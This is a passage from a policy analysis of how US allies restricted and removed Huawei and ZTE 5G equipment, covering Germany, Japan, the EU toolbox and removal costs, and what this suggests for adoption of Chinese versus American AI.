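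Fear of China could also explain the pattern. A state that fears China has reason to host American troops, buy American weapons and keep Huawei out, and it would keep Huawei out even if Washington had no opinion. Christie and colleagues could not control for this fear because they found no workable way to measure whether a state thinks China's intentions are aggressive. In *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior*, Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira (2024) use this kind of threat to explain bans and export controls on Chinese technology.

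The researchers also never tested the three explanations against one another in a single model. With so few states, they limited each model to a handful of variables, so none includes both troops and GDP. They prefer the patron-client explanation because all of its measures had effects in the predicted direction. But the threat model has a log-likelihood of −106.7, compared with −111.4 for the protection model, and values closer to zero indicate a better fit. The threat model scored better even though it covers 70 states and the protection model only 68, and its one extra variable is not enough to explain the gap. A state's own wealth and military spending thus predicted its position on Huawei at least as well as American protection did. Large states may also host more US troops, so part of the troop effect could be an effect of size.

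The trade result is weaker still, because missing data cut that model to 52 states. One of its numbers is also probably a misprint, because the standard error printed for imports from China implies a far more significant result than the one reported in the table and text. The table lists five cut-offs, whereas a four-point scale has three, so its coefficients seem to come from a six-point version that the researchers ran as a check. They say that version gave somewhat stronger results.

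The scores also have problems. A state could earn a 3 by signing a 5G security agreement with the United States, which friends of the United States are more likely to do, so the scale partly measures the friendship that is supposed to explain compliance. The scale is also closer to formal than to installed compliance, and it sometimes measures neither. Poland received a 4 for its toothless 2019 declaration. Norway and Portugal received a 3 because their operators had chosen other suppliers, although neither government had restricted Huawei. Italy, the Netherlands and Spain also received a 3, although ITIF found all three still using Huawei's 5G equipment in 2025.

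Several scores are also out of date. Canada banned Huawei in May 2022, which moves it from 3 to 4. Christie and colleagues moved Turkey from 2 to 1 after the operator Türk Telekom signed a memorandum with Huawei in March 2022. That now looks too simple. *Turkcell sets sights on 5G-A, 6G and AI* (Developing Telecoms) reports that another operator, Turkcell, has made a deal with Ericsson, and Computer Weekly reports that Turkey launched 5G in April 2026 with a rule requiring 60 percent local content. Vietnam had a 3 because its operators were avoiding Huawei, but by late 2025 Huawei and ZTE had won several 5G contracts there, as relations with Beijing warmed and American tariffs strained those with Washington (Reuters' *Huawei, ZTE seal 5G deals in Vietnam after US tariffs* (2025)).

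A second regression supports the main finding. *Technology War Frontier* (Li 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, covers 185 countries and records only whether each had banned Huawei or joined the Clean Network. About a fifth had done so. A country at the 75th percentile of American arms received was about 19 percentage points more likely to be in this group than one that received none. Countries that received more Chinese arms were less likely to be in it, as we would expect if arms suppliers in general gain influence over their customers. Trade with the United States again made no difference.

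Li finds that countries with more predicted trade with China were more likely to restrict Huawei, and attributes this to protectionism. The result probably conflicts less with the 70-state study than it seems to, because the thesis predicts trade from a country's GDP, location and distance from China instead of using actual volumes. A high value therefore largely identifies a big economy, and big economies were more restrictive in the 70-state study too. A larger worry is that Clean Network membership counts as a restriction, although several members kept their Huawei equipment.

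The link between American arms and a tougher formal position on Huawei is fairly solid, since it appears in two samples with different outcome measures. It is still an open question whether dependence on the United States causes that position.

### From excluding Huawei to adopting American AI

If the pattern holds for AI, states that rely on American protection will restrict Chinese AI more than others. Most will stop at partial measures, such as keeping it off government devices, and heavy trade with the United States will not by itself make a state more cooperative.

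Early figures on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, fit the first of these predictions. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) found the strongest use in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, none of which the United States protects. Use was low in North America and Europe, and Australia and Germany have tried to limit it, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). But American services face restrictions in several of the countries where DeepSeek is most used, and DeepSeek is the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones in many places. Availability, rather than alliances, could explain much of this pattern. Microsoft, the source of the figures, also competes with DeepSeek, and chatbot use is a poor guide to how many companies run downloaded Chinese models on their own servers.

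The 5G regressions cannot show whether security ties also lead states to choose an American product, since there wasn't one. Cloud computing is a better test. In *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2025) counted the large data centre clusters that three American and three Chinese cloud companies had in 37 other countries and territories in October 2023. They found 219 American clusters and 97 Chinese ones, and asked what predicted the mix in each place.

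Both security ties and trade predicted whether a cluster was American. A cluster was more likely to be American if its host country was a NATO member or another formal US ally, or imported more from the United States relative to China. It was less likely to be American if the country had been in a military dispute with the United States. A one-standard-deviation increase in relative imports raised the odds by 46 percent, compared with 35 percent for security cooperation. Finland, Norway and Sweden had only American clusters, while Thailand, a US ally that imports far more from China than from the United States, had only Chinese ones.

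When the researchers allowed for other differences between countries, the effects kept their direction but none was statistically significant. Cloud companies also build where they expect customers, so the clusters reflect business decisions as well as government policy. Still, the contrast with 5G makes sense. A government can exclude a supplier for security reasons alone, but adoption depends on customers, who tend to keep buying from the same places. Like Lee and colleagues, the researchers put more weight on the choices of the countries in the middle than on pressure from Washington or Beijing, because countries that had clashed with one of the two powers tended to avoid its clouds.

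A state can use American and Chinese AI side by side, so a single scale from acceptance to rejection would describe its position poorly. Hosting American troops would not give an ally's companies a reason to stop building products on free Chinese models.

Some Americans want to make US protection explicitly conditional. *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), an opinion article in RealClearMarkets, argues that the United States should link "defense partnerships to the adoption of the American AI stack". The regressions do not support this, because they measure the effect of protection that states already had, mostly without conditions about telecoms. When Washington did attach a condition to intelligence sharing, Britain did not comply, and Washington did not carry out its threat.

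Such a condition might even weaken the dependence it relies on. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that middle powers could no longer assume that alliance membership would keep them secure (China Focus, *The Alliance Tax*). Canada was among the allies that moved to a full ban on Huawei after 2021. A government that doubts American protection has less to lose by disappointing Washington, and it may not want to depend on the United States for its computing as well as its defence.

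## From announced restriction to removed equipment in allied networks

A government can restrict Huawei years before the country's operators remove any equipment. Christie and colleagues rated Germany's restrictions as considerable, 3 out of 4 on their scale. Yet *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited* (Rühlig, 2025) reports that the Chinese share of Germany's radio access network has not fallen and is forecast to be around 60 percent until at least 2028. Japan never announced a ban, but its operators kept Huawei out of 5G from the start.

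### Measuring what is in the network

Market analysts usually report a supplier's share of sales over a quarter or a year. *The Market for 5G RAN in 2024*, by the Danish telecom consultancy Strand Consult, argues that this is the wrong figure for judging security, because users are exposed to whatever equipment is already in the network. Suppose an operator has 100 base stations, 60 of them from Huawei, and each year replaces ten of those 60 with Ericsson equipment. Huawei's share of the operator's purchases drops to zero in the first year, but after three years 30 percent of the base stations are still Huawei's.

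No European country has removed its Chinese equipment all at once, according to Strand Consult. Operators stop buying it and replace the old units over time. Governments mostly allow three to five years for this, and some allow six or seven.

Germany has a large effect on the European total because its networks make up about a fifth of the market. An earlier Strand Consult survey, cited in The Daily Star's *Germany weighs curbs on Huawei*, found that Huawei supplied 59 percent of Germany's 5G radio network. If both figures are right, Huawei's German installations alone make up about 12 percent of Europe's radio equipment. ZTE sells very little in Germany, according to heise online's *German 5G networks*, so the 59 percent is also close to the total Chinese share. Strand Consult is openly hostile to Huawei and calls the company's prices predatory, but its survey counts installed equipment,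 which is the measure needed to track removal.

### Deciding without appearing to decide

Krolikowski and Hall coined the term "non-decision decision" for a restriction that a government imposes on a supplier without visibly choosing to. They found three forms, one in each country they studied. Japan hid its decision by leaving it unstated. Britain denied that it was free to decide, presenting its ban as the unavoidable result of the American chip rule. Germany divided its decision into small steps that attract less attention, spread over years of regulation.

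A government caught between Washington and Beijing loses something whichever way it chooses. If it never formally chooses, neither power can punish it for an announcement or demand that it withdraw a specific measure. Krolikowski and Hall compare this to governments using regulations to keep imports out less openly after trade agreements made tariffs harder to impose. They see signs of the same approach in France and India.

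The concept may be too broad. A decision qualifies if it is not explicit, not final, or not made all at once, and nearly all policies would meet at least one of these conditions. Even Britain's ban qualifies, although ministers announced it publicly, named Huawei and set a date. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the three countries to develop the idea, not to test it.

Krolikowski and Hall may also have mistaken deadlock for strategy. In Rühlig's account of Germany, the opposing camps in the ministries, parties and agencies all stayed strong enough to prevent a clear decision. The difference matters because a government that has secretly made up its mind will probably carry out its decision, while a deadlocked one may not.

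### Japan and the power to allocate spectrum

On 7 December 2018 the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported that Japan might bar Huawei and ZTE from government procurement. Three days later the government announced that it would consider security risks as well as price when buying equipment. It named no company, and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said the same day that the goal was not to exclude any specific firm. The major mobile operators soon said they would not use Huawei in their 5G networks, although nobody had publicly asked them to.

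The operators were about to apply for the frequencies they needed to offer 5G. Japan's communications ministry allocates frequencies using criteria it sets itself, whereas Britain and Germany auction them. On 14 December the ministry added a clause telling applicants to "pay attention to" government stipulations, including the new procurement policy, and to protect themselves against supply-chain risk. The wording was mild, but an operator that ignored it would have risked being refused frequencies.

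Japan also had little to remove. Of the four companies preparing to offer 5G, only SoftBank had Huawei equipment in its 4G base stations, so for the others the ban mainly ruled out future purchases. SoftBank was selling shares in its mobile business to the public at the time, and worries about replacement costs hurt the share price. In Germany, Chinese equipment made up 65 percent of Deutsche Telekom's 4G network, 55 percent of Vodafone's and 50 percent of Telefónica's, according to Strand Consult figures that Krolikowski and Hall cite. Japan's government could enforce an unannounced ban because it controlled spectrum, but a German government with the same power would still have faced years of replacement work.

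Abe continued to deny this, telling parliament in October 2019 that Japan's policy did not target any company or country and was not a response to an American demand. Not naming a target also helped Japan argue that it was respecting its World Trade Organization commitments.

### Germany's many small decisions

Each German step narrowed Huawei's position a little, or seemed to, and left the main question for later.

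| Date | What Germany did | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | The government told parliament that it had no legal basis for excluding a supplier and planned none | Whether it would change its mind |
| February 2019 | The cabinet decided against excluding Huawei and ordered new security requirements | What suppliers would have to prove |
| October 2019 | The network regulator required certification of critical components and a declaration of trustworthiness from suppliers | Whether a declaration from Huawei was enough |
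| April 2021 | Parliament added a political test of suppliers | Whether Huawei failed it |
| March 2023 | The Interior Ministry asked operators to list their Huawei components | What the ministry would do about them |
| July 2024 | The government signed contracts with the three main operators | The base stations |

Parliament added the political test against the wishes of Chancellor Merkel and her economics minister, Peter Altmaier. The Interior Ministry could now consider whether a foreign government controlled a manufacturer, as well as whether its products were technically secure. But according to Rühlig, Germany could exclude Huawei only if the Interior, Foreign and Economics ministries and the Chancellery all agreed, so any one of them could block an exclusion.

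American controls gave Britain a reason to stop using Huawei, but Deutsche Telekom, Huawei's largest German customer, prepared to keep using it. Because it expected American sanctions, Deutsche Telekom signed a confidential contract with Huawei to stockpile components containing American technology in European warehouses. The German state owns about 30 percent of Deutsche Telekom.

In 2023, Krolikowski and Hall expected the German rules to amount to a near-ban and thought Huawei unlikely to have a significant role over the coming decade. They also reported the view of many German commentators, correct so far, that "paper is patient", meaning that a law can go unapplied for a long time.

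### The agreement of July 2024

The Interior Ministry's request for a list of Huawei components followed a visit by Chancellor Olaf Scholz to the United States. By September 2023 an internal ministry paper referred to an "urgent need for action", and Berlin initially pushed for the complete removal of Huawei equipment by 2026. Deutsche Telekom called that deadline unrealistic, and Telefónica's German subsidiary said it would consider seeking damages from the government. The Chancellery sided with the Digital and Transport Ministry, which wanted a milder solution, mostly because it feared compensation claims. The Justice Ministry did not share this concern.

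The resulting contracts set two deadlines, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Greater security and technological sovereignty for the German 5G mobile network* (2024). By the end of 2026, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica must stop using critical Huawei and ZTE components in their 5G core networks. By the end of 2029, they must replace the critical functions of Huawei's and ZTE's network management systems, the software that operators use to configure and control their base stations.

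The contracts' requirements depend on what counts as "critical". Germany's Federal Network Agency publishes a list of critical functions, and a government reply published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, describes that list as decisive for classifying components. In 2024 the list covered the whole core network and network management but left out base stations.

The first deadline changed almost nothing. Deutsche Telekom's *Statement on the agreement with the German government regarding Chinese 5G components* says that the company's core network was already free of Chinese vendors. Only Telefónica still had some Chinese equipment in its core network, which it had already planned to remove.

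To meet the second deadline, operators have to replace only software, and possibly not all of it. The base-station computers run separate Huawei software that gives considerable control over the network, and Rühlig reports that most people read the agreement as allowing it to stay. If so, the agreement does little to reduce the danger of a shutdown.

The second step also depended on suitable replacement software, which Deutsche Telekom said nobody in the world yet sold. The company said that developing it would require manufacturers to cooperate. Germany's plan to depend less on Huawei therefore required Huawei to open its proprietary interfaces so that another company's software could manage Huawei's antennas.

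Interior Minister Nancy Faeser called the agreement "clear and strict", while Deutsche Telekom called it "a voluntary commitment". News reports often made it sound stricter than it was, and anyone who scored Germany from such reports would have recorded a ban. For example, Digital Watch's *Germany to exclude Huawei and ZTE from 5G network by 2029* reported that components such as antennas would be removed by 2029, although the contracts do not require this.

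Outsiders can hardly check what the operators do. The full contracts are secret. The law provides for a security review of the networks every two years, but the results are the operators' trade secrets, according to heise online's *5G Security Network*. In June 2026, *Bundesregierung fehlt Lagebild zu chinesischen Bauteilen* reported that even the government lacked a full picture of which Chinese components were installed where in German critical infrastructure, a category much wider than mobile networks.

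The contracts may even have made a real ban harder to impose. Operators that oppose stricter rules can now point to an agreement the government signed, and Rühlig thinks this increases the risk that the state would have to pay for any further removal.

### German base stations in late 2026

Germany could close the gap by adding base stations to the list of critical functions. The Federal Network Agency published a draft of its new security catalogue on 3 November 2025, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. The agency accepted comments until 16 January 2026, according to another law firm, Gleiss Lutz.

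In November 2026 German media reported that the agency planned to classify every function of a 5G base station as critical. According to dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), which summarises reports by Handelsblatt and Golem, the agency's reasons were that base stations perform central security and control functions and that a failure could spread beyond one region. Australia had reached a similar conclusion in 2018.

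All the network operators rejected the plan as disproportionate, according to the agency's summary of their comments. Deutsche Telekom warned that it would put coverage quality at risk. As of early November, the agency had neither adopted the new list nor given a date for doing so. Adopting it would let the Interior Ministry prohibit particular manufacturers' components, but the ministry would still have to do so and set a deadline for replacing them before operators had to remove any equipment.

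Chancellor Friedrich Merz had been firmer about 6G, saying in November 2025 that Germany would not allow Huawei hardware in those networks, according to Trivium China's *Germany to ban Huawei gear in 6G networks* (2025). That promise is easier to keep because operators have no 6G equipment to remove. Europe expects to introduce 6G from around 2030, shortly after the second deadline in the 2024 contracts.

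### The European Union's voluntary toolbox

Most member states did less than the EU's 5G Security Toolbox of January 2020 recommends. National governments, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency wrote it. It recommends assessing each supplier's risk profile, keeping high-risk suppliers out of critical and sensitive parts of the network, and using several suppliers to avoid dependence on one. It states that these parts include more than the core, and it accepts political as well as technical reasons for a restriction. But it is not legally binding, because network security is a national responsibility in the EU.

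Governments used this freedom in different ways. Sweden explicitly banned Chinese technology from critical parts of new 5G networks. France issued licences lasting only three to eight years, which made Huawei equipment a risky purchase because operators might not get a renewal. Italy gave its prime minister's office a veto and made the paperwork for non-European equipment so burdensome that buying from Huawei was often no longer worth the trouble. Hungary stayed open to Huawei.

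In 2019 an official from a northern European country told Rühlig that everyone was watching Germany, and that the rest of the continent would follow if Germany kept its market open. But Germany took so long that most other member states legislated first.

By June 2023, 24 of the 27 EU member states had adopted the toolbox or were preparing to, but only 11 had restricted any high-risk vendor, according to Strand Consult. The consultancy nevertheless expected the toolbox to effectively remove Huawei and ZTE from European networks. Its figures give little support for that forecast, at least on any predictable schedule.

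Some member states sharply cut the Chinese share of their radio networks within about two years, and Rühlig found no sign of the poor coverage that German operators had predicted. The switch was easier for these countries because they made it while installing 5G, when much of the equipment needed replacing anyway. Deutsche Telekom's American subsidiary also built its 5G network without Huawei.

### Trying to make the toolbox binding

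In January 2026, the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would remove much of this discretion. Kara (2026) explains in *EU’s Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology* that the revision would make the earlier guidelines binding, extend them to other critical infrastructure, and allow risk assessments and supplier exclusions at EU level. Seven months earlier, Rühlig had thought it highly unlikely that member states would accept binding rules for 6G.

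The proposed 36-month deadline is short by European standards. Britain allowed more than seven years, Poland's new law allows seven in most cases, and Germany's operators got more than five just to replace management software. Governments responded by asking for a more flexible deadline.

National control over security is also at stake. Magenta Telekom told Xinhua in November 2026 that Austria's telecom regulator had approved the Chinese components in its network. An EU-wide exclusion would override that decision. Another Austrian operator, Drei, said that Austria already had strict rules, which the EU should build on rather than duplicate. Although both companies have an interest in avoiding the expense, and Xinhua is the state news agency of China, which opposes the law, the conflict between national and EU approval is real.

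Spain and Germany are the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese technology suppliers, and by October 2026 their policies on Huawei seemed to be diverging. El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026) reported that Germany was clearing the way to expel Huawei, while Spain had decided to keep the company in its mobile networks. A Spanish telecom regulator had told Rühlig in February 2025 that "we need China for our development". Spain's Socialist party also opposed the European Parliament's plan to exclude Huawei.

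Even Germany's support for the EU law was uncertain. On 21 November, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act* that Deutsche Telekom was urging Berlin to resist it. The reported decision to drop the power to designate whole countries as risks followed a few days later. The law was still under negotiation at the end of November 2026, so the toolbox remained voluntary nearly seven years after its publication.

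### Did quiet bans avoid Chinese retaliation?

Beijing made clear that it would retaliate against countries that excluded Huawei. In December 2019 its ambassador in Berlin, Wu Ken, said there would be "consequences" if Germany excluded the company. Over the past decade China has bought 6 to 8 percent of German exports, and around the time of the threat Audi and Mercedes sold about a third of their cars there. China's ambassador in London suggested that Chinese investment in Britain might suffer. When Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer in 2018 on an American warrant, China detained two Canadians and released them only after her return three years later. China was responding to an arrest rather than a ban, but the detentions showed how much Huawei mattered to Beijing.

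Australia banned Huawei openly, and Krolikowski and Hall report that China responded with denunciations and bought fewer Australian goods. Rühlig names Sweden, Lithuania and the Netherlands as EU members that have faced formal or informal Chinese trade restrictions, but he does not tie all three cases to 5G. Lithuania's main dispute with China was over Taiwan.

Of the three countries that Krolikowski and Hall compared, only Japan escaped major Chinese pressure over its decision, which they attribute to the lack of an announcement. Speed may have mattered as much, because a threat is most useful while a government is still deciding. In Japan, only a week passed between the first report of a procurement ban and the spectrum guidelines. Germany debated in public for years and received threats without having banned anything. Huawei also had less business to lose in Japan, where only one operator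 had its 4G base stations.

Germany's 2024 agreement is a poor test of whether China will retaliate, because Huawei lost so little. According to Digital Watch, Faeser said that Berlin had informed Beijing and did not expect retaliation, although the Chinese embassy had warned of consequences. China's response to the European moves of November 2026 was also mild at first. Its Commerce Ministry expressed "serious concern" and asked the countries to correct their "erroneous practices", but Xinhua's *China voices serious concern over certain EU countries' ban on Chinese equipment* (2026) mentions no countermeasure.

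Australia and Japan fit the idea that quiet bans are safer, but two countries are not much evidence, and they also differed in other ways. It is easier to show that governments fear retaliation than that quiet bans reduce it. EU governments reportedly gave up the power to designate countries because they feared retaliation, even though China had not yet punished anyone for the proposal.

### Slow and invisible compliance in AI

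If allies treat AI as they treated 5G, some will agree to use American systems, or to keep Chinese ones out of sensitive work, and then take years to do it. A lot will depend on definitions, as it did in Germany. A ban on Chinese models in "critical" systems might cover a ministry's own chatbot but miss a contractor's product built on an open-weight Chinese model.

Allies could comply with AI restrictions faster than they did with those on 5G. Replacing a base station requires sending engineers to the site, while a company that uses a model over the internet can often switch suppliers by changing its software. Long delays would therefore indicate reluctance more often than technical difficulty. The exception is an AI system that a company or ministry has built closely around one model and would have to retest from scratch.

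But compliance would be harder to verify. German officials lacked a full picture of Chinese components in critical infrastructure even though operators know who made each of their antennas. A company can download a model without an invoice and run it on its own servers without telling anyone. American sales figures would not solve this, just as Huawei's sales share is a poor guide to what a network contains. A firm can pay for an American service and still do most of its work on a Chinese model. A better measure would be the share of an industry's or a government's AI use that runs on each supplier's models, which would probably require surveys or audits of users.

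Some governments may also restrict Chinese AI without making any commitment to do so. A government that awards public computing contracts, or decides which data centres get connected to the electricity grid, could steer companies away from Chinese AI, much as Japan used spectrum allocation to steer carriers away from Chinese equipment. Washington would miss this if it counted only signed commitments. Demanding a public pledge from such a government could even backfire, because it would give Beijing something to punish.

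## Price, finance and the cost of changing supplier

Cost explains much of the delay in removing Huawei. The company charged less than its rivals, Chinese state banks lent customers the money to buy, and operators with Huawei 4G equipment found Huawei's 5G equipment the easiest to add. An operator that switched usually paid the full cost itself, even though the whole country benefited from a safer network.

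### Cheap equipment and cheap loans

Huawei's prices are typically at least 30 percent below its competitors', according to Rubin and colleagues. They attribute this partly to Chinese subsidies, although direct research subsidies came to only about $1.2 billion over five years. Huawei's protected home market probably helped more. China makes up around 40 percent of the world market for 4G equipment, so Huawei could spread its research costs over large domestic sales.

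State-controlled banks also lent money to Huawei's customers. Rubin and colleagues cite a count of 99 loans worth about $14.8 billion. African buyers received 57 of them, worth $4.7 billion, an average of about $82 million each. The other 42 averaged about $240 million, and some of those went to Europe. The banks could charge low interest and pay out in advance, so an operator could start building without spending its own cash.

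A discount and a cheap loan reinforce each other. Suppose a competitor's network costs $100 million and Huawei's costs $70 million. An operator that borrows for ten years at 8 percent to buy the competitor's network pays about $14.9 million a year. If a Chinese bank lends it the price of Huawei's network for the same term at 3 percent, it pays about $8.2 million a year. The interest rates are invented, but at these rates a 30 percent discount becomes a 45 percent cut in yearly payments.

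*America Lost the 5G Race*, an essay from Carnegie Mellon University (Krejsa, Costello and Benich, 2026), says that American security warnings won sympathy but did not persuade developing economies to pay the higher price.

### How 4G radios tied operators to the same vendor

Rubin and colleagues estimate that Huawei won about half of the 4G market, mostly in emerging economies. This gave it a head start in 5G, because most operators first built 5G on top of 4G. In these networks, a phone connects to a 4G base station, which handles the control signals, and a 5G radio adds capacity. The two have to coordinate constantly, and in practice this worked best when the same company had made both. An operator that chose a new supplier for 5G therefore often had to replace its 4G radios as well.

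In a February 2020 call quoted by Strand Consult, Vodafone told investors that it could not justify spending heavily "to swap out modern 4G networks", and that it would have to delay 5G in any country that made it replace them. It had, however, agreed to remove Huawei from its European core networks within five years, at a cost of about €200 million.

An operator that was about to replace its 4G radios anyway could leave Huawei fairly cheaply, but one that had just installed them could not. In Denmark, two of the three national networks, TDC and Hutchison, had relied entirely on Chinese equipment and together served about 62 percent of mobile subscribers. Both changed supplier while modernising their networks, and Strand Consult says this did not delay Danish 5G. In June 2026 the measurement firm OpenSignal ranked Denmark first among 29 European countries for network performance.

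### When early removal is worth the cost

A government with risky equipment in its networks can order operators to remove it now, or let them wait until it wears out and then buy from a trusted supplier. Early removal is worth it only if:

expected harm avoided > unused life of the old equipment + price gap + disruption

The expected harm avoided is the yearly probability of an attack or shutdown, times the damage it would do, times the number of years gained by acting early. The unused life is the value of the service the old equipment could still have provided. The price gap is the extra cost of the trusted supplier's equipment over those years, since the operator will pay the higher price after that either way. Disruption covers rushed work, outages and postponed projects beyond what a normal replacement would cause.

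A hypothetical country has 10,000 Huawei base stations. Huawei's equipment costs €35,000 per site and a competitor's costs €50,000. Both last ten years, so each site costs €3,500 a year with Huawei and €5,000 with the competitor. The government is considering removing the Huawei equipment four years early.

| Cost of removing four years early | Per site | 10,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Unused life (4 × €3,500) | €14,000 | €140 million |
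| Price gap (4 × €1,500) | €6,000 | €60 million |
| Disruption | €5,000 | €50 million |
| Total | €25,000 | €250 million |

If a shutdown would cost the country €5 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, early removal avoids an expected €200 million of harm over four years. That is less than the €250 million cost of early removal, so the country should wait. If the chance is above 1.25 percent a year, it should act. Nobody can estimate the risk of a hostile shutdown that precisely, so two officials who agree on every cost could reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

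A ban on new purchases is much easier to justify than early removal. An operator that is buying anyway discards no working equipment and faces little extra disruption, so the harm avoided only has to exceed the price gap. In the example, the gap is €15 million a year, and the ban makes up for it if the shutdown risk is 0.3 percent. This fits the 2020 advice of Britain's NCSC, which recommended against new Huawei 5G equipment but was willing to keep managing existing equipment.

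The operator's calculation is different again, because it would bear only part of the damage. If it bore a tenth of the €5 billion, it would lose money by removing the equipment early even if the yearly risk were 10 percent. Warnings alone will rarely persuade such a company, even if it takes them seriously, so a government that wants early removal has to order it or pay for it.

### The American bill

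In the United States, Congress set up a programme under which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, reimburses small carriers for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion in 2020, but the approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

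That left a shortfall of $3.08 billion, and the FCC at first offered carriers only about 39.5 percent of their approved costs. In December 2024 Congress allowed the FCC to borrow the difference from the Treasury. The FCC (2026) announced in September that it had repaid the loan, with help from a spectrum auction that drew $3.57 billion in winning bids.

Removal was still slow. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reports that carriers had certified 53 of the main group of 126 projects as complete by June 2026, up from 13 in December 2025. Most of the rest received extensions to a deadline that had passed in May. The FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims by then, less than a third of the estimated cost, so the final bill is still unknown. Carriers blamed supply delays, labour shortages and the weather as well as the funding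 gap, so money alone would not have made removal quick.

### The dispute over Europe's bill

Estimates for Europe range much more widely, and most come from organisations with a stake in the answer. GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026) puts the cost of complying with the proposed EU removal law at €30 billion to €40 billion. GSMA Intelligence is the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association. The operators Deutsche Telekom, Fastweb, MEO, Orange, Telefónica, United Group and Vodafone sponsored the study and supplied its cost data. In September 2026, 17 telecom chief executives warned of costs of up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026).

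The seven groups account for 258 million of the EU's 588 million mobile connections. GSMA Intelligence calculated their average replacement cost per connection. It got the upper figure by assuming that all other operators face the same cost, and the lower one by assigning no cost to operators with no recorded Chinese equipment.

Strand Consult's *Fact-Check* rejects the result as several times too high. The consultancy has argued for years against using Chinese suppliers, and its rebuttal names no sponsor. Strand Consult says that only about 30 of the EU's roughly 100 5G networks will still have substantial Chinese radio equipment when the law takes effect, and that their owners kept it despite clear warnings. It also accuses GSMA Intelligence of treating all operators as equally affected, but only the upper figure does so.

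Strand Consult's main counterexample is Germany, where it estimates that replacing Huawei's 5G radio equipment would cost €2.5 billion. It bases this on about 46,000 sites at €50,000 each, although those figures multiply to €2.3 billion. Deutsche Telekom's share would be €1.1 billion, nearly four years of its estimated spending on German radio equipment. Strand Consult says Germany, Italy and Spain together have more than 55 percent of the equipment that EU operators must replace over the next five years.

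The estimated price per site may be too low. The Austrian operator Drei told Xinhua that replacing several thousand sites would cost several hundred million euros, which suggests a price closer to €100,000 each. But Drei would have to pay for the replacement, so it has reason to give a high estimate.

The European Commission expects changing supplier in mobile networks to cost €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years, or about €10 billion to €13 billion in total. GSMA Intelligence's estimate for mobile networks is €16 billion to €22 billion, less than twice as much. Its total also includes about €5 billion for fixed networks and €9 billion to €12 billion for the transport links that carry traffic between sites and cities, which the Commission did not count. TechRadar's *EU's Huawei purge could cost taxpayers a staggering €40 billion* finds a fourfold gap because it compares the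 Commission's figure with GSMA Intelligence's total.

Much of the remaining gap comes from differences in what counts as a cost. TechRadar quotes Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, director of the think tank ECIPE, who called the GSMA estimates "gross, not incremental", meaning that they include the cost of equipment that operators would have replaced anyway. The replacement rule supports his view, because it counts only the years of service lost. Strand Consult expects the law to take effect in 2028, so a three-year deadline would fall in 2031. Radios installed in 2020 or 2021 would be about ten years old by then and have little useful life left, though those installed later would have more.

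Strand Consult also relies on a weak comparison. It cites BT's estimate that Britain's restrictions on Huawei would cost £100 million a year for five years, much of it spending brought forward. BT gave that estimate on 30 January 2020, two days after Britain capped Huawei's role and almost six months before it ordered the company's removal from 5G, so the estimate was for a milder policy than removal.

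GSMA Intelligence also estimates that, with fewer suppliers, operators would pay about 24 percent more for mobile equipment. This accounts for most of an extra €8.5 billion in costs from 2027 to 2030. The estimate comes from a merger-screening tool that treats the ban as if the remaining suppliers had absorbed Huawei's and ZTE's customers, and GSMA Intelligence says the tool does not predict actual prices. Strand Consult replies that Europe accounts for only about 12 percent of world demand for radio equipment, and that prices fell as the number of suppliers shrank from more than 20 to a handful. However, better technology could explain the fall in prices. The concern about higher prices is stronger for fibre equipment, where Chinese firms hold about 70 percent of the world market and a ban would probably leave Nokia as the only large supplier.

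For mobile networks, the extra cost is probably closer to the Commission's estimate than to €40 billion. But that estimate excludes fixed and transport networks, which the proposed law also covers.

### How long each AI layer locks in a buyer

The same rule applies to a customer that wants to leave an American or Chinese AI supplier. The durations here are rough estimates.

| Layer | Main cost of leaving | Likely lock-in |
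|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Unused life of the chips, rewriting software | 3 to 6 years |
| Cloud contracts | Remaining commitments, moving data, rebuilding applications | 1 to 5 years |
| Models reached over the internet | Adjusting and retesting applications | Days to a few months |
| Downloaded models adapted in-house | Repeating the adaptation and testing | Weeks to about a year |

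Chips and data centres are the most like base stations. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost about $6.4 billion. An owner that replaced its chips two years into a five-year life would give up most of the use it had paid for. But it could keep the building and power supply and perhaps sell the chips, whereas American carriers had to dispose of the Huawei equipment they removed.

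Software also makes American chips harder to replace. Most AI developers use CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's chips, and switching to another maker's chips can mean rewriting and retesting their code. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives to CUDA as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that for at least the next few years, even Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

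A cloud customer doesn't own the hardware, so it loses no equipment by leaving. But it may have committed to spend a set amount over several years, and it would have to rebuild any applications that depend on services specific to that provider. A customer that only rents computing power can leave much sooner.

Models used over the internet are the cheapest to replace. The buyer has nothing to write off, and the main work is checking that the new model does the job as well as the old one. A much smaller risk could therefore justify banning a supplier's service than would justify removing base stations, unless the replacement costs a lot more to use.

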